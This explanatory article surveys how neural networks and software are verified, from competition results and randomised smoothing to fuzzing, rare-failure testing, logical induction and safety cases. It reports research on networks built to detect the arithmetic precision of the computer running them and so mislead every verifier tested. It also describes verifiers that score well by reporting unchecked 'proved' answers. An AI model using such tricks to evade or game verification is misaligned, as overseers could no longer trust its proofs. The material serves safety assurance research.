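VNN-COMP has compared neural-network verifiers every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of questions in the regular track. The 2026 regular track had 13 verifiers and 24 sets, with 3,373 questions in total. The time limits for all the questions in a set were supposed to total at most six hours.

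The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on seven of these sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 63.5% | 16.5% | 20% |
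| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 69.5% | 19% | 11.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times as large as the bigger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and straight lines bound such products less tightly.

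α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 questions, or 94%, across the whole regular track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for counterexamples and computes bounds but never splits, settled 46%. SuperSimple proved nothing on the CIFAR-100 networks, because the people who proposed those questions had already removed the ones that basic bounds could settle. As with the SAT competitions, the percentages therefore don't show how well the programs would do in ordinary use. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months, using the AI tool Claude Code to write it.

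Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. Before the competition, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one network, the verifier proved that 66.0% of the images were classified correctly and would stay so under small changes, and it timed out on 6.6%. For a wider version of the network, it proved 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. The true share of such images is between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the second, so either could be more robust.

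### When "proved" is wrong

A verifier may have a bug, or it may analyze a slightly different network from the one that runs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the sum rounds to 100,000,000, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, a function used in some networks. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input rises, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it sometimes does.

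Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks could mislead every verifier they tested. The experiment shows that a proof about exact arithmetic gives little protection against a supplier who wants to deceive the verifier. It does not show how often errors occur in practice, because ordinary networks are not built to do this.

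The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers received at least one penalty in the regular track. Agate, an early prototype, received 955 penalties, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT received 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Ladner and colleagues count false proofs together with refutations that lacked a valid counterexample, so these totals overstate the number of false proofs.

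If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply the input that causes the violation. The organisers run the network on that input, which must lie exactly within the allowed region. If the output violates the property only when they allow for an error of 0.0001, the second verifier still gets its points, but the result does not count against verifiers that reported a proof.

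This procedure cannot expose a false proof if nobody finds a counterexample. Two sets of questions address this problem. One encodes 3-SAT formulas whose answers the organisers already know, and the other includes counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on the second set.

For most questions nobody knows the right answer in advance. The verifier Act reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points. The proposers had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples, and no verifier found a counterexample to any of the rest, so a program that always answered "proved" would have got the same score. Act's answers may be correct, but it received ten penalties on other sets, so its extra proofs need independent confirmation.

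A verifier can answer many questions correctly without proving anything. SobolBox reports "proved" when sampling and optimisation find no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound, yet it correctly answered all 60 questions about one aircraft taxiing controller. Under the scoring rules, guessing "proved" raises the expected score whenever the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. Ladner and colleagues aim in the long term to require proofs that a separate program can check, as SAT solvers already provide.

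### How far this is from a language model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16 and over two million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition. Researchers have obtained bounds for parts of smaller language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports bounds for the attention step in the first layer of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Attention determines how much each word draws on the others. The bounds hold for every input in a small neighbourhood, and computing them took about a second per sample. The method also worked for the second of GPT-2's twelve layers, but these results give no bounds on the whole model's output.

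Claims about a language model also tend to cover far more inputs than claims about one image. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible full-length inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) translates transformers of the kind used in language models into weighted automata, simple machines that read a text symbol by symbol and assign it a number. Methods from automata theory can then be applied, but the translation still takes too much computation for practical language models.

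In theory, transformers are harder to verify than ReLU networks if their inputs can have any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers a simplified kind in which each position attends to exactly one other. Deciding whether two such transformers always agree is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it is among the hardest questions a program can answer with an exponential amount of memory. The proof uses transformers that encode enormous counters, so a small transformer may misbehave only on an extremely long input. The paper also cites two results for other kinds:

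- For transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, verification is at least as hard as every question whose "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in exponential time.
- For some transformers with no limit on the number of digits, including those with softmax attention, the usual kind, verification is undecidable.

The first result puts verification outside P without any unproved assumption. The second does not apply to language models in use, because they have a fixed maximum input length and finite precision, as Agarwal (2026) notes in *No Certificate for Alignment*. The question is decidable in principle for these models, since a program could try every input. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) finds only a few works on verifying transformers and calls for research into which cases are decidable.

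### Which properties have a formula

The competition's questions concern outputs with a clear meaning. One set is about whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within the physical limits of the lines and generators, and another is about whether a larger input always gives a larger output. The new version of the competition's input language can also express properties that compare several networks or several runs of the same network.

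"The model never gives harmful medical advice" has no such formula, because nobody has defined harmful advice in terms of a network's output numbers. Engineers can state a narrower property, such as "the output never contains this password", or use a second network to evaluate the output. One set in the competition uses the second approach to check whether a network that generates road images puts a vehicle at the requested distance. A second network estimates that distance from the image, and a proof shows that its estimate is always close to the requested distance. The vehicle in the image could still look much nearer or farther away.

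The sentence classifiers in the table show a related difficulty. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting lists. The verifier checked whether the small network classified every point in the box correctly.

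A proof covers every rewording inside the box, but another rewording with the same meaning might fall outside it. A counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, so the 61% of properties that α,β-CROWN refuted do not all correspond to sentences that the classifier mislabels. The language model itself was not verified.

### Statistical certificates

If a full proof takes too long, random sampling can provide a weaker guarantee. Two verifiers in the competition, NNV and n2v, can use conformal prediction for this. In a simple version, the program runs the network on 999 random inputs from the region and records the largest error. Another input drawn the same way has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a larger error. The size of the network hardly matters, because the program only has to run it. But the guarantee covers only random inputs, so it does not rule out a larger error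 on an input that an attacker picks deliberately.

Randomised smoothing does cover every small change, including an attacker's. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The user replaces the classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the image many times and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise on each input number follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives the top answer with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then no change smaller than

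R = σ × z(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Here z(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the input numbers.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top answer from the others and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Moving the image a distance r lowers the top answer's probability to the chance that a standard normal variable is below z(p) − r/σ. That probability falls to one half when r = σ × z(p), so this distance is R. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, z(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

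The program has to estimate p by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives R = 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More copies would raise R only slowly. Cohen and his colleagues used this method to certify that 49% of the ImageNet photographs they tested would be classified correctly under any change smaller than 0.5. A change of that size could shift one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or all 150,528 values by about a third of a brightness level each.

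The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is usually less accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary one and needs many runs for each answer. With 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten in 10,000 certificates may be wrong on average. When certification fails, the method gives no counterexample, so the user learns only that it could not establish robustness. Text needs a different kind of noise, because adding a small number to a word does not produce another word. In *SAFER* (2020), Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu replaced words with random synonyms, and their certificates cover only substitutions from a fixed list.

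## How much confidence does an unfinished analysis justify?

A search that finds no counterexample to a claim makes the claim more likely to be true. How much more likely depends on the chance that the search would have missed a counterexample if one existed, which is usually hard to estimate.

Let p be the probability that someone gives the claim before the search, and let S(T) be the chance that a search of length T misses a counterexample that exists. If the claim holds, the search is certain to find nothing. If it is false, the search still finds nothing with probability S(T). The total probability of finding nothing is therefore p + (1 − p)S(T), and the claim holds in the part that has probability p. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the claim after an unsuccessful search is

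p / (p + (1 − p)S(T)).

In terms of odds, the search divides the odds on the claim by S(T).

Suppose that p is 0.5 and that the search finds half of all counterexamples within an hour. The table compares two ways the search might progress after that. In the exponential case, the search finds half of the remaining counterexamples in each further hour, so S(T) = 1/2ᵀ. In the heavy-tailed case, S(T) = 0.5/√T, a pattern similar to some solvers' running times.

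| Hours without a counterexample | Probability of the claim, exponential | Probability of the claim, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.86 |
| 100 | above 0.999999 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | above 0.999999 | 0.995 |

The search would have to run for about 250,000 hours, or 28 years, to reach 0.999 in the heavy-tailed case. Both cases give the same value at one hour, so someone who knows only the median finding time cannot tell which column applies.

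### Why the chance of a miss is rarely known

Measuring S(T) requires many false claims of the same kind and the time the search takes to refute each one. Existing records contain only the counterexamples that somebody found. They omit the ones that take longest to find, so estimates of S(T) based on them are too low. Testers can plant faults and time the search, but planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

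An unusual fault can make the estimate wrong even if the measurements are good. If 5% of the possible faults are of a kind the search can never reach, such as an error that needs more steps than a bounded search examines, then S(T) never falls below 0.05. With p = 0.5, the probability of the claim then never rises above 0.952. An adversary who knows the search method can put the fault where the search will not reach it, so that S(T) is 1 and an unsuccessful search leaves the probability at p.

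Some randomised tests avoid this problem because the chance of a miss comes from the test's own random choices. The Miller–Rabin test checks whether a number is prime. If the number is not prime, each round has at most a 1/4 chance of failing to detect this, whichever number it is. About one in 345 odd numbers with 300 digits is prime, so the odds that a randomly chosen one is prime start at 1 to 344. If ten rounds find no evidence that it is not prime, the odds become at least 3,000 to 1 in favour. Few searches for software faults have such a bound.

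The formula also changes if the program was looking for a proof at the same time. Suppose that a solver proves 90% of the true claims of some kind within an hour but refutes only half of the false ones. If it times out on a claim that started at 0.5, the new probability is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

Here the timeout is evidence against the claim, because a true claim would probably have had a proof by then.

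### When to stop fuzz testing

Software testers face this problem daily. Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, runs a program on millions of generated inputs and records any crashes. After a day without a crash, the tester has to decide whether to continue. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next input reveals a bug nobody has found yet.

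A tester can't measure the residual risk directly without knowing the bugs, but can estimate an upper limit. An input that triggers a new bug does something that no earlier input did, so the residual risk is at most the discovery probability, which is the chance that the next input does something new. In practice, testers count an input as doing something new if it runs a piece of code that no earlier input ran.

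Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrowed the Good–Turing estimator from ecologists, who use it to judge how many species they have not yet seen. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how to apply it to a fuzzing campaign that has found no bugs. To estimate the chance that the next input will run new code, the tester counts the pieces of code that exactly one input has run and divides by the number of inputs. If there are 50 such pieces after a million inputs, the estimate is 50 in a million.

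This works because any input can be taken out of the record and treated as the next one. That input would have discovered something new exactly when it ran a piece of code that no other input ran. The share of inputs that did so is a natural estimate of the chance that the real next input will discover something new.

The argument assumes that all the inputs come from the same random source, but most modern fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which keep any input that reaches new code and generate variations of it. The chance of finding a particular bug can therefore rise over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and found that the older estimators greatly underestimate the risk of a greybox campaign. A tester who stops when such an estimate reaches the allowed level might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

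Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of estimator to correct for this. The Reset estimator counts rare code only from when the fuzzer last added an input to its collection. The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each input in the collection and averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each input. Lee and Böhme later tested both on eight widely used programs. They ran each 24-hour campaign 20 times and continued to 48 hours to see how often new code actually turned up.

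The Reset estimates were too low by a factor of at least 100 for every program, and typically by a factor of about 2,600. The Mean Local estimates were too high, typically by a factor of about 70. An overestimate wastes testing time, but an underestimate can lead a tester to release a dangerous program.

Much of the excess comes from code that always runs together. In one of Lee and Böhme's examples, after 99 inputs, four pieces of code have each run on only one input, so the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth input then enters a branch about a thousand pieces long. The count jumps to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that ran code no other input did, rather than the pieces of code. That gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. For fuzzers that do not learn, this cut the typical error to about a fifth. For greybox fuzzers, the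 estimates were still typically about 33 times too high.

They also compared the estimates with real bugs in four programs, using a fuzzer that does not learn. The new estimator overstated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, and the Good–Turing estimator by a factor of about 125 to 3,600. Overstating this chance is safer than understating it, but four programs with about five bugs each are a small sample. The sample also included only bugs that fuzzing could find within a day. A bug in code that many inputs have already run, such as a division by x − 7 that fails only when x is 7, does not add to a count of rarely run code until an input triggers it.

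A low residual risk also doesn't mean that the program is probably free of bugs. It applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Testers can't solve this problem by calculating how much reachable code remains to be covered. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that an efficient way to calculate this exactly would solve the whole problem of software verification.

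### Testing for very rare failures

Some systems must fail so rarely that no realistic amount of testing can show that they meet the requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a system used in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

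A system that fails at a constant rate of λ per hour passes a test of T hours with probability e^(−λT). This is the S(T) of a search for failures. A system at the limit of λ = 10⁻⁹ passes a million-hour test 99.9% of the time, and a system a hundred times worse still passes 90% of the time. It would take about three billion hours of testing, or 340,000 years, to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure in a system at the limit.

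Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, it will run for an average of 1.14 million years before it first fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but they note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Testing can go faster if a system receives few inputs in service and can process them quickly. For a system that receives one input a day and can be tested on one every tenth of a second, the expected time with a single copy falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years.

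Fixing bugs during the test does not make the requirement practical to meet. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed bugs. If this trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system show the same diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

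Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a tester may conclude from a test without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system under test that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. The tester must therefore observe a billion hours without failure before the system has an even chance of surviving a billion more.

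Stronger prior beliefs can shorten the test, but then the conclusion depends mostly on those beliefs. In the simplest version of the calculation, the tester adds the hours tested to the median time to failure they already believed in. A tester who wants a median of a million hours after testing for 1,000 must therefore start by believing it is 999,000. A good record with earlier products gives only limited support. If a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, and the tester started with no opinion of it, the estimated chance that the next project fails is still 1 in 12.

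In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on the debate and wrote that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts about the simulator, and about the program that judges whether each answer is right, limited what those tests could show. They also denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit for all systems, although many people had assumed they had. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

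One response is to ask for less prior belief and assume the worst about the rest. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes this method, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose an engineer is 80% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands but has no further opinion. After 3,000 tests without a failure, how confident may the engineer be that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000? In the least favourable case, the 80% sits exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. The confidence is then

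0.8 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 0.98.

No number of successful tests is guaranteed to raise confidence in the original limit of 1 in 10,000 above 80%, because the true rate might be just above that limit. The engineer also has yet to justify the 80%.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to use the method after release, called "confidence bootstrapping". A company deploys autonomous vehicles in stages. The early stages expose few people to risk, and safe operation during them supports stronger predictions for the later stages.

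### Can a statement have a probability before anyone proves it?

Unlike a failure rate, which is a fact about the physical world, whether a conclusion follows from its premises is already settled by logic, even if nobody knows the answer. Standard probability theory therefore requires the probability that the conclusion follows to be either 0 or 1.

Probability theory spreads probability over situations, and a statement's probability is the total for all the situations in which it is true. For example, the statement "if both rules of the machine guard hold, the blade does not run while the door is open" is true in all eight rows of the truth table, so its probability is 1 however probability is spread over the rows. The theory does not allow a designer to answer 0.5, even one who has not yet checked the table. By the same reasoning, someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic has to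 be certain of every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved.

The usual defence of these rules is that anyone who breaks them can accept bets that are certain to lose money. If the designer sells a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar when the statement is true, the loss is guaranteed. But a bettor who wanted to obey the rules when betting on the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π would have to compute the digit first, which could cost far more than the prize.

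In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposed tying the rules to what a person knows instead of to what is logically true. A statement then remains possible for a person until they know it is false. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B, so they need not yet be certain of B. This permits the designer's 0.5, but it gives little guidance on which probabilities are reasonable for unproved statements.

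Haim Gaifman made the idea more exact in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He assigns probabilities to a limited set of statements and requires them to respect only the logical relations that the reasoner can establish with limited means. For the digit of π, the reasoner can easily establish that exactly one of the ten possible answers is right, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Giving each digit 0.1 meets this condition, but so does giving 0.9 to the digit 7 and dividing the remaining 0.1 among the others.

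### Logical induction

A person who gave 0.9 to the digit 7 for one distant digit of π after another would eventually notice the mistake. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turns this into a general test of a reasoner's probabilities over time. In a shorter account, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain it as a stock market:

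1. A theorem prover runs in the background and proves more statements each day.
2. Every day the reasoner sets a price for each statement it is considering. A share pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5.
3. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader can be any strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time.
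4. The reasoner passes the test if no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 90 cents for a long series of digits, and only a tenth of them turn out to be 7. A trader who sells one share on each digit earns 90 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. At 80 cents a share, the trader's total profit grows without limit, so the reasoner fails. To pass, its prices have to approach 10 cents, even for digits the theorem prover will not reach for a very long time.

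The same test also ensures that if a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices approach a dollar as they appear on the list, often long before the prover reaches them. Some statements never get a proof or a refutation, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why their prices need not fall to zero. The market values a trader's shares in every situation consistent with the proofs so far, so a share in such a statement can still be worth something.

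Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can pass the test. Each day, their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, limits their losses, and searches for prices at which the traders together could gain almost nothing. The algorithm requires far too much computation for practical use.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit. The test rules out unlimited profits, but a trader may make a billion dollars before the prices improve. A reasoner could set every price at 50 cents for the first million days and still pass if it behaved well afterwards, because a trader's profit over those days is finite. The theorem is therefore no help in judging whether today's price for a particular safety claim is any good. It shows that reasonable probabilities for unproved statements are possible in principle, and gives a standard they should eventually meet.

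### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, is working on estimates that would be useful sooner. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds on the way mathematicians often treat two quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Such an argument gives an estimate without proving anything, and a later argument can change the estimate.

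Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three things happen together, and each has a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Running the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the probability of each of the three events. If someone then shows that the third event always follows the other two, the estimated probability of a catastrophe rises from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻¹².

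The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that an estimate based on a network's structure can always be at least as accurate as random sampling in the same amount of time. More exactly, every network should have an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that a program can use to make such estimates. A person would not need to understand the explanation. The researchers expect the program to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives these networks a lot of structure.

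Such a program would use test results very differently from a fuzzer. Suppose a function takes inputs of 20 binary digits, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. The center's method would give 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because there is no reason yet to think that the tested inputs are typical. Even if the function always returns 1, the method could not give an estimate of 1 without an explanation of why it does.

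In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reported a method that competes with sampling, in theory and in practice, at estimating how many points satisfy a list of random linear inequalities. It extended the method to related problems, such as estimating the share of truth-table rows that satisfy a random propositional formula. By May 2026, the center had also announced fairly general methods for problems that involve averages of random products. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about earlier work on rare outputs, reports that methods that use a network's internal structure beat naive sampling at estimating how likely those outputs are.

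#### Objections and replies

A tiny correlation can make a very small probability estimate badly wrong. In the example with three events, a common cause with a probability of one in a trillion would make a catastrophe a million times more likely than the estimate. Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini report that the versions failed together much more often than independent versions would, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone. The center replies that a good explanation has to include such connections, but nobody can yet show that an explanation has left none out.

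Mathematics has similar cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions a heuristic argument that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. In a simple version of such an argument, let X be the larger of a and b, which leaves X choices for the smaller. The nth powers near Xⁿ are about nXⁿ⁻¹ apart. If the sums behave like random numbers, one expects about

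X / (nXⁿ⁻¹) = 1 / (nXⁿ⁻²)

solutions for each X. For n = 4, all the values of X above 1,000 together contribute only about 1/4,000 of a solution, so a search up to 1,000 that finds nothing is strong evidence. For n = 3, the terms add up without limit, which suggests infinitely many solutions. There are none, as Leonhard Euler argued in the 18th century, because cubes have a structure that the estimate ignores.

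People can also skew an estimate with real correlations, for example by mentioning only the ones that lower it. Christiano and colleagues name this as their main open problem. They want a method that accepts sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones, and they propose conditions it should meet. They also describe a simple method that turned out to be inadequate.

Even if a good explanation exists, finding it could take exponential time, as finding a proof can. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore has a second version of its conjecture, in which a program builds the explanation during the network's training and takes about as long as the training does. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* includes the defence that training already finds a network's structure without anyone specifying it, so a similar process might find the explanation. This is a hope, and ARC itself has drawn attention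 to a series of posts about the obstacles by David Matolcsi, a former researcher.

The evidence so far comes mostly from random problems and small networks. One commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* found heuristic arguments useful but saw no results that justified basing the whole programme on them. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the work "an ambitious bet".

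## How do safety arguments rest on incomplete analysis?

A safety argument can rest on an unfinished proof if its authors state what the proof leaves open and deal with the gap in some other way. For example, engineers in aviation and nuclear power may narrow the claim or back up a complicated system with a simple one. AI companies have begun to write similar arguments, but theirs rely far more on testing and monitoring than on proof.

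### What a safety case contains

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a packing machine might have a blade behind a door and a computer that controls it in twelve operating modes. Its safety case might look like this.

| Part | Content |
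|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody can touch the moving blade through the door. |
| Argument | In every mode, the controller cuts the motor's power within 0.3 seconds of the door opening. The blade stops within 0.5 seconds of losing power. A hand needs at least one second to reach it. |
| Evidence | Proofs about the controller in eleven modes; 500 measurements of the stopping time; the distance from the door to the blade |
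| Stated doubts | The solver timed out on cleaning mode. The brake may wear. |

If the three statements in the argument are true, the claim follows, because the blade stops at least 0.2 seconds before a hand can reach it. But the first statement covers twelve modes and the proofs cover only eleven. The eleven successes are weak evidence about cleaning mode, because a difference in that mode's code may be why the solver timed out.

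Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method called *Assurance 2.0* (2020) to make such gaps easier to see. People writing a safety argument may use only five kinds of step, each with conditions they have to check. If they split a claim into parts, for example, they have to show that the parts cover the whole claim, which would expose the missing mode here. The steps should be deductive wherever possible, so that any remaining uncertainty lies in the evidence and the assumptions. The writers also record every defeater, a doubt that would undermine the argument if true, and their answer to it. They aim for a conclusion that no foreseeable new information would overturn.

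*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports Bloomfield and Rushby's argument that no single number can express confidence in a safety case. They want reviewers to ask how strongly the evidence and argument support the claim, which objections people have raised and answered, and which doubts nobody could resolve. Someone then has to decide whether the risk from those doubts is acceptable and record the decision. An engineer who leaves cleaning mode out of the list because it is probably fine has also accepted a risk, but without telling anyone.

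### What to do about the missing proof

The simplest remedy is to narrow the claim. The owner can disable cleaning mode and claim only that the machine is safe in the other eleven modes. This works if cleaning mode is unavailable, but not if the manual merely advises against using it.

The engineers can also redesign the controller to make it easier to verify. If each mode has its own code for checking the door, they could replace all twelve versions with one short routine that runs in every mode. A single proof about that routine may then be enough, provided no other code can switch the motor back on.

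Another option is to guard the unverified part with a small verified one. A door switch could cut the motor's power without going through the controller. The switch's logic is simple enough to check with a truth table, and the claim would no longer depend on what the controller does in cleaning mode.

None of these measures protects against a false premise, such as the assumption that a worn brake still stops the blade in half a second. The proof is useful only while its premises hold, so the owner needs to know when one fails. A sensor can measure the stopping time whenever the machine stops, and keep the door locked if the time exceeds the limit.

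The controller also needs a rule for when it cannot determine whether it is safe to leave the power on. If the signal from the door is missing, the door may be open or the cable may be loose. Refusal by default means treating "unknown" as "unsafe", so the controller cuts the power.

The aviation guidance DO-333, published in 2011, explains how applicants can use formal methods as evidence for airborne software under the main guidance, DO-178C. They have to justify that the method is sound, and state and justify their assumptions. They may use proofs for some requirements and tests for others, so a proof attempt that times out on one requirement need not invalidate the evidence for the others. They always have to run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about a program does not show that the hardware runs it correctly. When proofs replace tests of the code, applicants also have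 to look for code that serves no requirement, since a proof of the listed properties might not reveal it.

### The possibly perfect backup

The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim the software was perfect. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes work prompted by the difficulty of assessing the two systems together.

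With two ordinary systems, or channels, one cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities. Suppose each channel fails on 1 in 10,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor has to shut down. If the failures were independent, both channels would fail together once in 100 million demands. But suppose that all the failures occur among the hardest 1% of demands, where each channel fails 1% of the time. Both then fail together on

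0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1/1,000,000

of all demands, which is 100 times as often.

Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking a different question about the backup. Instead of estimating how often it fails, they estimate the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that at least one possible demand would make it fail. Let pA be the probability that the main channel fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that the backup is imperfect. Both channels can fail together only if the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect backup, namely that it fails whenever the main channel does. For a main channel that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and a backup with a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, this gives

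P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB = 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Multiplying is legitimate here because perfection is a property of the backup's whole design. A hard demand can make the main channel fail, but it cannot change whether the backup contains a fault. The bound needs several assumptions:

- "Perfect" means that the backup never violates the safety requirement that really matters. A backup that only meets its written specification may still be imperfect.
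- Either channel can make the system safe on its own, and the two share almost no equipment.
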